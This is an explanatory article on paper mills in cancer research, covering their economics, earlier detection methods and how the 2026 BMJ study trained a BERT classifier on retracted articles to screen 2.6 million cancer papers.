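# The 2026 machine-learning screen of cancer research for paper-mill articles

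## Paper mills and cancer research up to 2024

A paper mill is a business that produces scientific manuscripts, often with invented data, and sells them or their authorship to researchers. In January 2026, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues published a large search for such papers, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, in *The BMJ*, a British medical journal. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles and ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%) as having wording similar to that of the retracted articles, but this similarity alone does not show that a paper is fake.

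In the 1970s, "paper mill" meant a firm that sold essays and theses to students, according to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022). The trade in research papers came to international attention in 2013, when the journalist Mara Hvistendahl described in *Science* how Chinese firms offered authorship and whole manuscripts for sale. It had probably begun earlier, since the oldest article later retracted as a suspected mill product appeared in 2004. That date comes from Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*, which condenses a six-month investigation by a journalist and two computer scientists. Much of what is known about mills in cancer research comes from the group of Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney.

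### What a mill sells, and to whom

A paper mill's basic product is a place in a paper's author list. Mills advertise papers online, and the price depends on the buyer's position in the list and the journal's impact factor. The impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive, and universities widely use it as a mark of prestige. Wittau and Seifert (2024) write in *How to fight fake papers* that the mill then handles the whole publication process, so a buyer needs little or no scientific experience. Byrne and colleagues write that mills also sell complete manuscripts for a team to sign and datasets that clients can add to their own manuscripts. Some mills also cite their earlier products in later ones, which helps the client and raises the journal's citation count.

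In a study of International Publisher LLC, a Russia-based paper mill, Anna Abalkina traced 434 publications to the firm and valued the author places it offered between 2019 and 2021 at $6.5 million, according to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct. That figure is the total list price, and the firm may not have sold every place. Its customers came from more than 300 universities in at least 39 countries.

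A manuscript still has to get past a journal. Some fake manuscripts are good enough to convince the reviewers. A mill may also send the same manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it, or supply false names and contact details where a journal lets authors suggest their own reviewers. Some mills pay editors. Bishop (2026), in *Paper Mills*, reports that an organisation in China offered to pay the scientist Csaba Szabo to help place articles; Szabo played along to learn how the scheme worked and could have made thousands of dollars. Bishop thinks the easiest method is for a mill to get its own person appointed as an editor, because the boom in new journals has left many publishers careless about whom they recruit.

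Templates make paper mills profitable. A writer takes a plausible study of one gene in one kind of tumour, replaces the name of the gene or the disease, and keeps the structure, many of the sentences and often the figures and tables. Each further paper then costs almost nothing to produce. Scancar and colleagues based their study on the guess that the mills also recycle titles and abstracts.

Most buyers have employers who demand publications without giving them the time, training or equipment to produce any. Hospital doctors are the usual example. Wittau and Seifert write that doctors in China often cannot win promotion without papers, yet can hardly do good research with a full load of patients. Cash bonuses for publication add to the incentive, because they can cover the mill's fee. Some buyers may not know the extent of the fraud, since some mills may claim to use real data. In Sami's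 *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* (2026), Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, a news site on withdrawn papers, says of the mills, "This is literally organized crime." Sami also attributes the trade to careers that depend on how much a person publishes and where.

Retractions give this picture some support. A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, and the Retraction Watch database is a public record of retractions with coded reasons, one of which is "Paper Mill". In March 2022 Byrne and colleagues searched the database and the wider literature for cancer papers that journals had withdrawn because of a mill, an undisclosed third party or the sale of the article. They found 204, all from China, and 186 of them had authors at Chinese hospitals. This fits the account of doctors and quotas rather well, but three quarters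 of the notices belonged to mass retractions, and two journals, *RSC Advances* and the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry*, issued 113 of them. A few editors looking in one place could have produced much of that pattern. The Russian mill's customer list shows that the market is wider than this sample suggests.

### Why cancer research is exposed

Of the same 204 papers, 167 named a human gene in the title. Byrne and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort of doing the research with the effort of faking it. To study what a single gene does in a cancer cell, a laboratory must find funding, get approvals, buy reagents, make the experiments work, repeat them and write them up, which can take years. The results are a few graphs and some images of cells or protein bands, which anyone with basic text and image software can invent. Faking the enormous dataset from a whole-genome study, by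 contrast, may take about as much effort as collecting it. Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, suggest that mass-produced gene papers could be orders of magnitude quicker and cheaper to produce than genuine ones.

Paper mills also have a large supply of topics. There are some 40,000 human genes, most of which have had very little attention, and researchers can plausibly study any of them in many cancers with the same few techniques. Applying one template to every gene in 20 cancers would produce 800,000 different papers. Each would look new because nobody had yet examined that gene in that tumour, and journals often accept that as a justification for a study.

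Few researchers can spot an odd result about a gene that hardly anyone studies. Reviewers are volunteers, too few for the number of manuscripts, and they generally assume that the experiments took place. *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* describes how the journal's editor, after learning about mills, stopped every manuscript in the pipeline and asked authors for their original data. The journal never published ten papers it had already accepted, and another 30 dropped out during review. Almost none of the authors replied, even after as many as ten reminders.

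Other editors noticed the same subjects recurring. A contributor to a COPE forum (2020) listed papers on small non-coding RNAs (genetic molecules that do not code for proteins) and cancer among the warning signs, and in *A new chapter for a better Bioscience Reports*, the journal's editors named cancer biomarkers and single-gene studies.

Much of the case still rests on reasoning about what would be profitable, and Byrne and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical research on mills exists. Gene papers may also be over-represented among the fakes that people catch, because outsiders can check a gene sequence against a public record but have no comparable way to check a survey of patients. Still, the economic argument and the editors' experience support the same conclusion, and it would be surprising if mills had overlooked such a convenient field.

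Fraudulent papers can disrupt the work of honest researchers. Frank Cackowski, an oncologist at Wayne State University in Detroit, read a 2018 paper linking a little-known molecule, SNHG1, to a chain of reactions that Cackowski was studying in prostate cancer. Cackowski and a colleague, Steven Zielske, ran experiments and found no link. Zielske then noticed that two graphs in the paper, supposedly from different cell lines, were identical, and reported this anonymously on PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published papers. The journal retracted the article for falsified materials or data, Live Science reports. Byrne closed a cancer laboratory in 2017 because of fake papers about the genes it had studied for two decades.

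### How big the problem looked before 2026

Two estimates did most of the work in discussions before the BMJ study, and they measure different things.

The first estimate comes from Adam Day, who runs Clear Skies, a London company that sells software for spotting mill products. Richard Van Noorden reported it in *Nature* in November 2023. Day compared 48 million papers published since 2000 with known paper-mill articles and found strong textual similarities in about 400,000, including about 70,000 from 2022 alone, according to Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works*. That is under 1% of papers over the whole period and between 1.5% and 2% of those from 2022. Day also had subject labels for 2.85 million of the 2022 papers. Among these, the share with strong similarities was a little over 3% in biology and medicine and well below 0.5% in economics.

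The figure of 3% of biomedical papers covers a single year and counts papers that resemble known paper-mill products. Nobody investigated the 400,000 papers individually. Day had not published the analysis or explained how its software works, partly to avoid helping the mills, and critics worried that the software would flag honest authors whose writing followed a common pattern. Elisabeth Bik and David Bimler, who are both experienced at finding fabricated papers, thought the figures possible but on the high side. Day thought them too low because the software can recognise only mills whose work is already known. Day also told the Live Science investigators that the share in some subfields, such as cancer, might be much larger than 3%, but gave no figure.

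The second estimate covers manuscripts submitted to journals, many of which the journals reject. In June 2022 COPE and STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, reported on about 53,000 papers submitted to six publishers. The suspect share ranged from 2% to 46%, depending on the journal. Most journals could expect around 2%, but the share rose sharply where mills had already got papers accepted. This may be because mills return to journals that have accepted their papers. Plagiarism Today's *Paper Mills* gives the report's average as 14%. Because the share varies so much, a single journal's experience is a poor guide to the literature as a whole.

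Other methods gave very different estimates. Wittau and Seifert cite a count in which retractions for mill involvement made up about 0.01% of all papers published in 2019. This is surely far below the true share of mill papers, since journals retract only what someone has caught. Bernhard Sabel and colleagues put potential fakes at 28.8% of biomedical papers from 2020 and later revised this to 11%. They had relied on signs such as private email addresses, which many honest authors use, and Wittau and Seifert consider both numbers overestimates. Before 2026, the evidence supported little more than that the share of mill papers in biomedicine was probably a few per cent and that the share in cancer research was probably higher.

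### The Hindawi retractions

Paper mills got into the open-access publisher Hindawi on a large scale. Hindawi, founded in Egypt, had more than 200 journals and had grown by offering quick publication and many special issues, which are themed collections run by guest editors. The American publisher Wiley bought it in 2021 for $298 million, according to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*.

Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) made the problem public in September 2022. Hindawi had found peer review rings, groups of people who approve one another's papers with little scrutiny, and had traced the same names across journals. Another 1,200 retractions were announced in April 2023. Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) described the guest editors as "either asleep at the wheel or perhaps knowingly looking the other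 way". By December the year's total had passed 8,000, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year. According to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35–40 million for that financial year and decided to drop the Hindawi name.

In May 2024 Wiley closed 19 of the former Hindawi journals. Scancar and colleagues put the two-year total of retractions at nearly 11,000, while a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by UKSG (2024) puts it at more than 11,300. The closures are usually described as part of the same scandal. Wiley acknowledged that fraudulent studies had affected some of the 19 titles but blamed other factors, such as low submission rates, and called the decision normal business practice, according to Chemistry World's *Nineteen journals shut down by Wiley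 following delisting and paper mill problems*.

The investigators in the first Hindawi cases relied largely on records of who had reviewed which papers. Such records can show that the publication process was corrupt without showing that the data in each paper were made up. Any later method that uses retracted papers as its examples of fraud may therefore include some papers whose data were not made up.

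### How to judge a screening test

A program that sorts millions of papers is a screening test, and the usual way to judge one comes from medicine. Its sensitivity is the share of paper-mill articles that it flags. Its specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves unflagged. Researchers can measure both on papers whose origin they think they know. A reader who has a flagged paper on the desk wants a third number, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged papers that really come from paper mills. That depends on the first two and also on the prevalence, the true share of paper-mill articles in the literature:

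positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose doctors test 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, with a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The test detects 90 of the 100 sick people but also gives a false alarm for 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Half of the 180 positive results are wrong, so the positive predictive value is 50%. If only 10 of the 1,000 people have the disease, the same test detects 9 of them and gives 99 false alarms, so about 8% of the positive results are correct.

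## How suspect papers were detected before the BMJ study

The first systematic evidence of mass-produced papers in cancer research came from Jennifer Byrne, whose group had first described the gene TPD52L2 in 1998. Over the next 18 years, only 19 papers named the gene in their title or abstract. Five of them were published within a year of one another, in 2014 and 2015, by teams with no apparent connection. Each studied a different cancer, but all five described much the same experiments and presented the results in the same order.

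All five papers were knockdown studies, in which researchers give cancer cells a short piece of RNA that matches a gene, reducing the gene's activity, and then measure whether the cells grow more slowly. For comparison, other cells receive a "non-targeting" piece, which should match no human gene. In *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments*, Byrne and Labbé (2016) found that one of the papers gave the same sequence for both pieces, so the two groups of cells had received the same treatment, yet the paper reported a clear difference between them. The journal retracted the paper. According to the retraction notice, the authors had outsourced the experiments to a biotechnology company.

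Byrne and Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, then looked for similar papers using a measure of shared vocabulary called intertextual distance. It is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. Among 4,094 papers from one medical journal, the average distance was 0.65 and only 1% of distances were below 0.55. Among the five TPD52L2 papers and ten similar ones, the average was 0.44. Byrne and Labbé used these figures to pick out candidates, searched Google Scholar for the RNA sequences and read the results. They identified 48 papers, all from China. In 30 of these, the non-targeting control appeared to be a sequence that matches TPD52L2, and most of the 30 studied different genes.

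A wrong control can spread innocently, since laboratories copy sequences from one another. That does not as easily explain why separate laboratories would also arrive at the same figures. Byrne and Labbé suspected that companies were supplying data, some of it invented. The real experiments would take six months to a year, so they could cost more than a finished manuscript, which sold for $1,600 to $26,300 according to the 2013 investigation in *Science*. *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (Labbé et al., 2019) reports wrong reagents in 38 of the 48 papers. By then journals had retracted 14.

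With this method, someone has to read every candidate, and a search that starts from five papers will mostly find papers like those five. Byrne and Labbé did not try to be exhaustive.

### Wrong sequences and cell lines

The reagents, or experimental materials, in these papers are short strings of genetic code, usually written out in full so that other laboratories can order the same ones. Besides the RNA pieces for knockdowns, the most common are primers, pairs of short DNA strands that mark off the stretch of a gene that a laboratory wants to copy and measure. Readers can't tell by eye which gene a sequence matches, but they can look it up in a public database.

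Labbé's group automated the lookup in a program called Seek & Blastn. It extracts each sequence from a paper along with the words that describe it, searches the database for the gene the sequence matches, and flags any mismatch with the description. A sequence may match a different gene from the one named in the paper, in which case the results are about the wrong gene. It may match no human gene, in which case there should be no results. Or a supposedly non-targeting control may match a gene, which makes it useless for comparison.

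Park and colleagues ran the program on more than 11,700 papers. Some came from searches built around earlier suspect papers, and the rest were from two journals, *Gene* and *Oncology Reports*. The program flagged 3,423 papers, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 712 of them, about one in five, contained wrong sequences. In *Oncology Reports*, the confirmed papers made up between 8.3% and 12.6% of each year's articles from 2014 to 2018. In *Gene*, the share was never above 4.2%.

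The types of errors suggest fabrication. Most of the faulty primer pairs should have produced nothing, but the papers reported plausible measurements from them. About a fifth of the wrong primers matched the intended gene in another species, usually a rat or mouse, which is a strange mistake for a specialist in human genes. Retraction Watch's *Sequence errors are ‘canaries in a coal mine’ in genetics studies* describes a doctoral student who found that a supposed primer for the gene SNHG14 matched a different gene, then found the same problem in 19 more papers, each in a different journal. But honest researchers also make cut-and-paste errors and copy faulty sequences from published work, and Park and colleagues think that some of the 712 papers they identified almost certainly describe genuine research.

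Most of the 712 papers were about well-known genes, although Byrne's group had expected mills to prefer obscure ones. The main genes in these papers had a median of 167 earlier publications, compared with 31 for a human gene picked at random. Park and colleagues suggest that a familiar gene may interest editors more and attract more citations.

Prestigious journals also published papers with wrong nucleotide sequences. In *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* (2024), Pathmendra, Park and colleagues checked 500 papers from four years of *Molecular Cancer*, whose impact factor rose from 4.3 in 2014 to 27.4 in 2020. They found at least one wrong sequence in 91 papers, and the share reached 38% in 2020. In *Oncogene*, they checked only 2020 papers about two kinds of non-coding RNA and found wrong sequences in 21 of 52.

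Longer lists of sequences may account for part of the 2020 figure for *Molecular Cancer*. The median number of sequences per paper rose from 8 to 32 over those years, and a longer list gives more chances for honest error. Pathmendra and colleagues doubt that this explains the rise, because they found no significant link between the number of sequences in a paper and the number of wrong ones. But they tested this only among papers that already had an error, so their result doesn't rule out a partial effect.

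The checkers also had to do all of this by hand, since most *Molecular Cancer* papers put their sequences in supplementary files, where Seek & Blastn could not check them. They had to check 6,647 sequences for this one journal. Tired checkers make mistakes, and heavy users of the online database can lose access.

Cell lines offer a similar check. A cell line is a population of cells that can grow in the laboratory indefinitely, and researchers use it as a stand-in for a particular tumour. The best known, HeLa, came from the cervical cancer of a patient named Henrietta Lacks in 1951. HeLa cells grow so aggressively that they take over other cultures. For instance, they have replaced every known stock of BGC-823, which many papers still describe as stomach cancer.

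Contamination of this sort is poor evidence of a paper mill, because it is common among honest laboratories. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, counted 32,755 articles based on misidentified cells, many from leading scientific countries. A cell line that nobody can trace is more suspicious. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, examined 420 papers containing any of eight names that looked like misspellings of real lines, such as "BGC-803". In 235 of them, the name referred to a separate cell line. The team could find no account of how these lines were established. Some papers named a supplier whose catalogue did not list the cells, and others mentioned genetic profiles that the team could not find.

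In *Non-verifiable cell lines*, Richardson (2024) describes a 2021 stomach cancer paper that reports separate experiments in BGC-823, "BGC-803" and "BSG-823". Richardson, who worked on the study, grants that the last two lines might exist but thinks it much more likely that their names began as typing errors and came to be treated as separate lines because mills check facts carelessly. Measurements on cells that never existed are hard to explain innocently, though an author might have mislabelled a real line.

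Reagent checks can only be used on papers that name a sequence or cell line, and they require the full text. The BMJ model, which uses only titles and abstracts, later flagged about 72% of the cancer papers that these three studies had singled out.

### Duplicated images and tortured phrases

Much of the investigation on PubPeer concerns pictures. Cancer papers often include photographs of cell colonies and of western blots, which show proteins as dark bands, and the same picture sometimes appears under two different labels, either within one paper or in papers by different teams. Piao and Zhang's *Knockdown of SNHG16 suppresses the proliferation and induces the apoptosis* (2024) is a typical case. According to its retraction notice, its pictures of leukaemia cell colonies closely resembled pictures in an earlier article, by different authors at different institutes, about a benign tumour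 of the blood vessels. Piao and Zhang did not answer the journal's questions, and the notice does not mention a paper mill.

Comparing images across papers can also expose a series of suspect papers. According to the limbic, a medical news site, Byrne and a group of image specialists linked about 400 papers through similar blots, plots, bar graphs and titles.

Image checks have produced more public complaints than any other method, but they miss papers without images and mills that make a new image for every client. A copied image also doesn't prove that a mill was involved, since individual researchers copy images without outside help. Image and sequence checks seem to overlap little. Of the 91 *Molecular Cancer* papers with wrong sequences, 26 had comments on PubPeer, nearly all about images, and only four had comments about the sequences.

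Some suspect papers could be detected by their "tortured phrases", which are odd rewordings of standard terms, such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer. These phrases appear when someone runs copied text through software that swaps words for synonyms to get past a plagiarism checker. Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues drew attention to them in 2021. A computer can search millions of papers for known examples, and no expert in the field would write "bosom peril". But the search works only on text that has been through such software, so it misses papers built from a template in ordinary scientific English with a new gene name in each copy.

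### Clusters of similar papers

If paper mills work from templates, their papers should cluster together when a computer groups the literature by wording. Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA*, using 153,943 papers from 2000 to 2023. Journals had retracted 2,961 of them, including 1,165 with signs of paper-mill involvement, and PubPeer users had commented on 9,108. The team located the papers on an existing map of biomedical research, for which a language model had converted each abstract into numbers and a second program had placed similar abstracts near each other.

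The retracted papers were clustered. Journals had retracted 6.1% of the papers in the region that the map labels "Cancer", compared with 1.92% of non-coding RNA papers overall. That region contained a tight group of 452 papers, of which 340 followed one of a few stock title formats and 416 mentioned osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in the title. Fewer than one in twenty titles elsewhere in the region mentioned it.

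Retractions and comments depend partly on which papers critics have examined, so papers that nobody had questioned provide a better test. Lou and colleagues ran an image-checking program, FigCheck, on 325 such papers from the tight group, and it marked suspected duplication in 124 (38%). They treat this as an indication of misconduct, not proof. The result still suggests that investigators can use wording to find suspect papers before anyone has complained.

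In another region of the map, on the border between cancer and biochemistry, 6,330 papers shared a single title format, but journals had retracted only three of them. Whole fields adopt a common writing style, so a program that flagged papers only for formulaic writing would raise many false alarms there.

Lou and colleagues found the highest retraction rates among the least-studied molecules, at about 20% for those with ten papers or fewer. Park and colleagues saw the opposite, but the two groups counted different things. Park's figures cover protein-coding genes, and a mill could easily pair an obscure RNA with a famous gene in the same paper. Many of the titles in Pathmendra's sample from 2020 combine the two.

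In *Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References*, Whamond, Barnett and Byrne looked for signs that readers could spot without special training. They compared 22 retracted paper-mill articles with 100 others from prestigious cancer journals. The discussion sections of the retracted articles contained more background material and more references that had not appeared earlier, rather like a second introduction. This is at most weak evidence because only 22 retracted articles were studied, and many honest authors also pad their discussions.

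### Programs trained on retracted papers

Another approach is to train a computer model to distinguish retracted papers from unretracted ones. Two studies published in 2025, one by Bless and colleagues and the other by Fletcher and Stevenson, did this with papers from all disciplines. According to Scancar and colleagues, the Bless study found that retracted papers had a narrower vocabulary, more repeated words and distinctive phrases, in both abstracts and full texts. Such studies showed that text alone could help predict which papers journals would retract.

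In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate system for biomedicine. They collected 12,192 articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and used 10,000 of them to train a language model with eight billion parameters. The model receives each article's title and abstract, along with information about the authors, their institutions and the journal, including ratings of their reputation. It predicts whether the article has been retracted and writes an explanation. The data contained no explanations, so a larger model wrote them for the training.

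Chen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

A perfect score is 100. On 500 articles about various diseases the system scored 68.6. They also tested it on 1,192 articles about four cancers that they had kept out of the training data:

| Test set | Articles | Share retracted | F1 score |
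|---|---|---|---|
| Various diseases | 500 | 22.4% | 68.6 |
| Breast cancer | 300 | 25.0% | 76.7 |
| Lung cancer | 300 | 38.7% | 82.3 |
| Ovarian cancer | 292 | 38.0% | 77.4 |
| Colorectal cancer | 300 | 33.0% | 75.8 |

The average over the five sets was 76.2, while the best of the simpler classifiers trained for comparison averaged 66.9. Four other language models without this training did much worse, averaging between 16.9 and 48.5.

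These scores would not carry over to the literature at large. Between a fifth and two fifths of the test articles had been retracted, whereas journals have retracted about 0.08% of papers across all disciplines. Because retractions are so rare, most of the papers the system flagged would be false positives if it ran on the whole literature. The reputation ratings improved the predictions, but Chen and colleagues found that they could also count against little-known authors and journals, and that reducing this bias made the system less accurate.

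Retraction is also an imprecise sign that a paper came from a paper mill. Journals also retract papers for honest error, plagiarism and missing ethical approval, while a fake that nobody has caught is labelled genuine in the training data. There may be many such undetected fakes. Byrne reports in *Post-publication corrections in preclinical cancer research* that of 686 papers from Park's list that had no correction when the study came out, 95% still had none.

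Such an approach had been tested in cancer research, but only on the four cancer sets, which held 1,192 articles, and the target was retraction for any reason. Scancar and colleagues' statement that nobody had tested it in the field is therefore slightly too strong. Publishers and companies such as Clear Skies had their own screening tools, but outsiders could not inspect how they worked. Nobody had published a method for recognising paper-mill articles in cancer research and run it across the field.

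The BMJ team thought that a model trained only on original cancer research might do better than a general one. They expected templates to differ between fields and types of article, so that a laboratory study of a tumour and a review of treatments would use different stock sentences. If so, the narrower model would have a clearer pattern to learn. They also guessed that the templates extended to titles and abstracts, which are free to download for millions of papers. In that case, the model would not need the full texts and supplementary files that the reagent checks require.

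## How the model was built and trained in 2025

Four researchers in France and Australia built the model. Baptiste Scancar, the study's first author, was a research engineer in statistics and computing at Institut Agro in Rennes, where David Causeur also worked. Jennifer Byrne was in Sydney, and Adrian Barnett was at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Byrne and Barnett had already worked together on the study of discussion sections in retracted mill articles.

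The team downloaded the literature in March 2025 and checked its example papers in June. A preprint was on bioRxiv by 6 September, when Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) listed a model that flagged "almost 10 percent of cancer research literature as being paper mill papers". That wording overstated the result, since the model had measured only resemblance to paper-mill articles. In *Biology In Silico Seminar (BIS2)*, the announcement of a talk five days later, Scancar (2025) wrote more cautiously that up to 10% of cancer papers "might originate from paper mills". Even "up to" is not quite right, because such a model also misses some mill articles. *The BMJ* published the final version on 29 January 2026.

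### The paper-mill examples

The examples of mill articles came from the Retraction Watch database, which held 64,457 records in June 2025. Scancar and colleagues discarded papers missing from PubMed and records of lesser actions, such as corrections and expressions of concern (editors' warnings that a paper may be unreliable). Of the remaining retractions, 5,657 had the reason "Paper Mill", and 2,270 of those were in the team's collection of cancer papers. The team excluded 68 whose original text had been replaced by a retraction notice, which left 2,202 articles.

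The 2,202 articles appeared between 2007 and 2024, with a peak in 2022. Many had authors at Chinese institutions. Wiley published the most, through Hindawi, followed by Spandidos Publications and Informa. Their titles often mentioned microRNAs, long non-coding RNAs or lung cancer.

The evidence that these articles came from mills varies in strength. Publishers have no common way of investigating suspect papers, and the "Paper Mill" tag records how Retraction Watch's staff interpreted each publisher's notice. The Hindawi articles need particular caution because some may contain real data. The examples also cover only mills that have been caught. Scancar and colleagues expect their model to recognise the kinds of text in its training examples and to miss other kinds, so it could miss every article from a mill that uses its own templates and has had no retractions.

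### The control papers

The team also needed examples of genuine papers, which were harder to find because no database lists papers proven to be genuine. A random sample of cancer papers would have included undetected fakes. If 10% of the literature came from mills, about 220 of 2,202 randomly chosen controls would have been mill articles labelled "genuine". Scancar and colleagues therefore took their controls from places where they expected hardly any fakes.

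About a third of the controls were randomly selected cancer papers from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, three countries with no paper-mill retractions in the Retraction Watch database. Roughly another third came from *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, whose prestige the team treated as a guarantee of reasonable quality. None of these journal papers came from China, Taiwan or the three Nordic countries.

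With only those papers as controls, the model might have learned only to recognise the English of Chinese authors, because so many of the retracted articles came from China. To prevent this, the team added 101 papers by researchers at Chinese institutions from the same four journals. It kept this group small to limit the risk of including paper-mill articles. It also added 600 of the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin but where the database recorded only one paper-mill retraction in cancer research. Together these two groups made up nearly a third of the controls.

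The researchers then checked every control paper on PubPeer and removed any that had drawn a complaint. This excluded papers with known problems, but most papers have never had a critical reader on PubPeer. Scancar and colleagues describe the controls as "proxies for quality research, not verified genuine papers".

A bigger problem is that the controls differ from the retracted articles in more than honesty. A paper in *Cell* usually reports a large project with many kinds of experiment, whereas an honest hospital team that studies one gene in one tumour will write an abstract much closer to a mill's. The Nordic controls include ordinary papers like this because the researchers chose them at random, but every Chinese control came from an elite journal. A model trained on these examples could score well while separating the two classes partly by prestige or subject. Scancar and colleagues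 concede that their choice of controls may have sharpened the contrast between genuine and fabricated text, and critics objected to it in the spring of 2026.

### Training, tuning and testing

The team randomly divided the 4,404 papers (2,202 retracted articles and 2,202 controls) into three sets, each with equal numbers of retracted articles and controls.

| Set | Paper-mill articles | Controls | Total |
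|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,541 | 1,541 | 3,082 |
| Tuning | 385 | 386 | 771 |
| Testing | 276 | 275 | 551 |

The team trained the model on the training papers and used the tuning papers to compare versions of it. They kept the test papers aside until the end, when the chosen version classified 91% of them correctly.

Because the model works sentence by sentence, the team kept all the sentences from each paper in the same set. Splitting an abstract between the training and test sets would have made the test too easy. Two articles from the same mill could still end up in different sets, and they might share most of their wording. A separate test used 3,094 suspected mill papers from lists compiled by integrity experts, and 3,100 new controls. The team removed any suspected papers that were also among the Retraction Watch cases. The new controls came from the same three Nordic countries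 and the same four journals as the earlier ones, so this test did not check the model against a new kind of genuine paper.

### How BERT sorts sentences

In a QUT press release (2026), Barnett called the model "a scientific spam filter". The comparison describes the training well. Programmers give a spam filter thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and the program adjusts itself until it can reproduce those marks, without anyone writing rules for what spam looks like. The comparison works less well once the filter is in use, because anyone can recognize a spam email at a glance and correct the filter's mistake, but establishing that a paper is fake can take months.

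The team adapted BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT first breaks a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers of calculation then adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens around it, so the word "line" ends up with different numbers in "cell line" and "first-line treatment". The Google researchers had trained BERT by hiding some of the words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and adjusting the model to predict them.

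In *The landscape of biomedical research*, González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used a relative of BERT to turn about 21 million abstracts into 768 numbers each, then tried to predict a paper's field from the ten papers with the most similar numbers. The prediction was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. A much simpler method based on word counts reached 65.2%, so most of the information about a paper's field lies in its vocabulary. A fraud detector trained on such numbers can therefore easily learn to recognize a paper's subject instead of signs of fraud.

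In its original form BERT does not sort anything. Scancar and colleagues took the public version and added a final layer that turns the numbers for a sentence into a probability. Such a layer usually multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, as follows:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A large positive total gives a probability close to 1, a large negative total gives one close to 0, and a total of zero gives 0.5. During training, the program calculates the probability for a sentence and compares it with the correct label, which is 1 for a mill article and 0 for a control. It then slightly changes the weights in the final layer and inside BERT to reduce the error. After many thousands of these changes, the probabilities match the labels fairly well.

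The model stores what it learned in about 110 million numbers rather than as a list of suspicious phrases, and Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell directly which features of a text it relies on. They withheld the model and its code so that mills could not use them to test manuscripts, a decision that drew criticism.

### From sentences to a whole paper

The model received only the title and abstract of each paper. Unlike Pub-Guard-LLM, it had no information about the authors, their country or the journal. The team also removed journal-specific formatting, because the model could otherwise have learned which layouts were common among retracted papers and flagged every paper that shared them.

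BERT takes at most 512 tokens at a time and ignores the rest. Scientific terms often break into several tokens, so a long abstract full of gene names can exceed the limit and lose its end, where the results and conclusions usually appear. *A Narrative Review on the Application of Large Language Models* describes a BERT-based program that extracted the main elements of clinical trials from their abstracts. The program worked well except on the statistical analyses, and its developers suspected that the token limit was partly responsible.

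To avoid losing text, Scancar and colleagues split each title and abstract into sentences and ran them through BERT one at a time. In training, every sentence had the label of the paper it came from, even though many sentences in mill articles are ordinary. A remark that lung cancer kills many people appears in both fake and genuine papers, so it comes with both labels, and its predicted probability of coming from a mill article should settle somewhere in the middle. A stock sentence that appears mainly in mill articles should get a probability near 1. But the same would happen to an ordinary sentence that is more common in the retracted articles merely because of their subject.

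For a new paper, the model calculates a probability for each sentence, and the paper's score is the plain average:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of sentences, counting the title as one. The following example has a title and a five-sentence abstract. It is invented, including the molecule "miR-X" and all the probabilities.

| Invented text | Invented probability |
|---|---|
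| Title: miR-X promotes the growth of gastric cancer cells | 0.92 |
| Gastric cancer is a common cause of death worldwide. | 0.55 |
| The role of miR-X in gastric cancer remains unclear. | 0.85 |
| We measured miR-X in 62 pairs of tumour and normal tissue. | 0.60 |
| Knockdown of miR-X slowed growth and induced cell death. | 0.90 |
| miR-X may be a new therapeutic target in gastric cancer. | 0.88 |

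The six probabilities add up to 4.70, so the score is 4.70 ÷ 6, or about 0.78. Suppose the sentence about tissue samples had instead been an odd and specific one, such as a report that the effect vanished in one batch of cells, with a probability of 0.10. The total would drop to 4.20 and the score to 0.70. Changing one sentence in a six-sentence text can move the score by at most a sixth. A single stock phrase therefore cannot get an honest paper flagged unless the paper's score is already close to the threshold, whereas a search for tortured phrases needs only one "bosom peril" to flag a paper.

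Averaging ignores the order of the sentences. That order might have been useful, since the five TPD52L2 papers that started Byrne's investigations had presented their results in the same order. Scancar and colleagues tried a second statistical model that took each sentence's position into account, but it did no better, and they kept the average.

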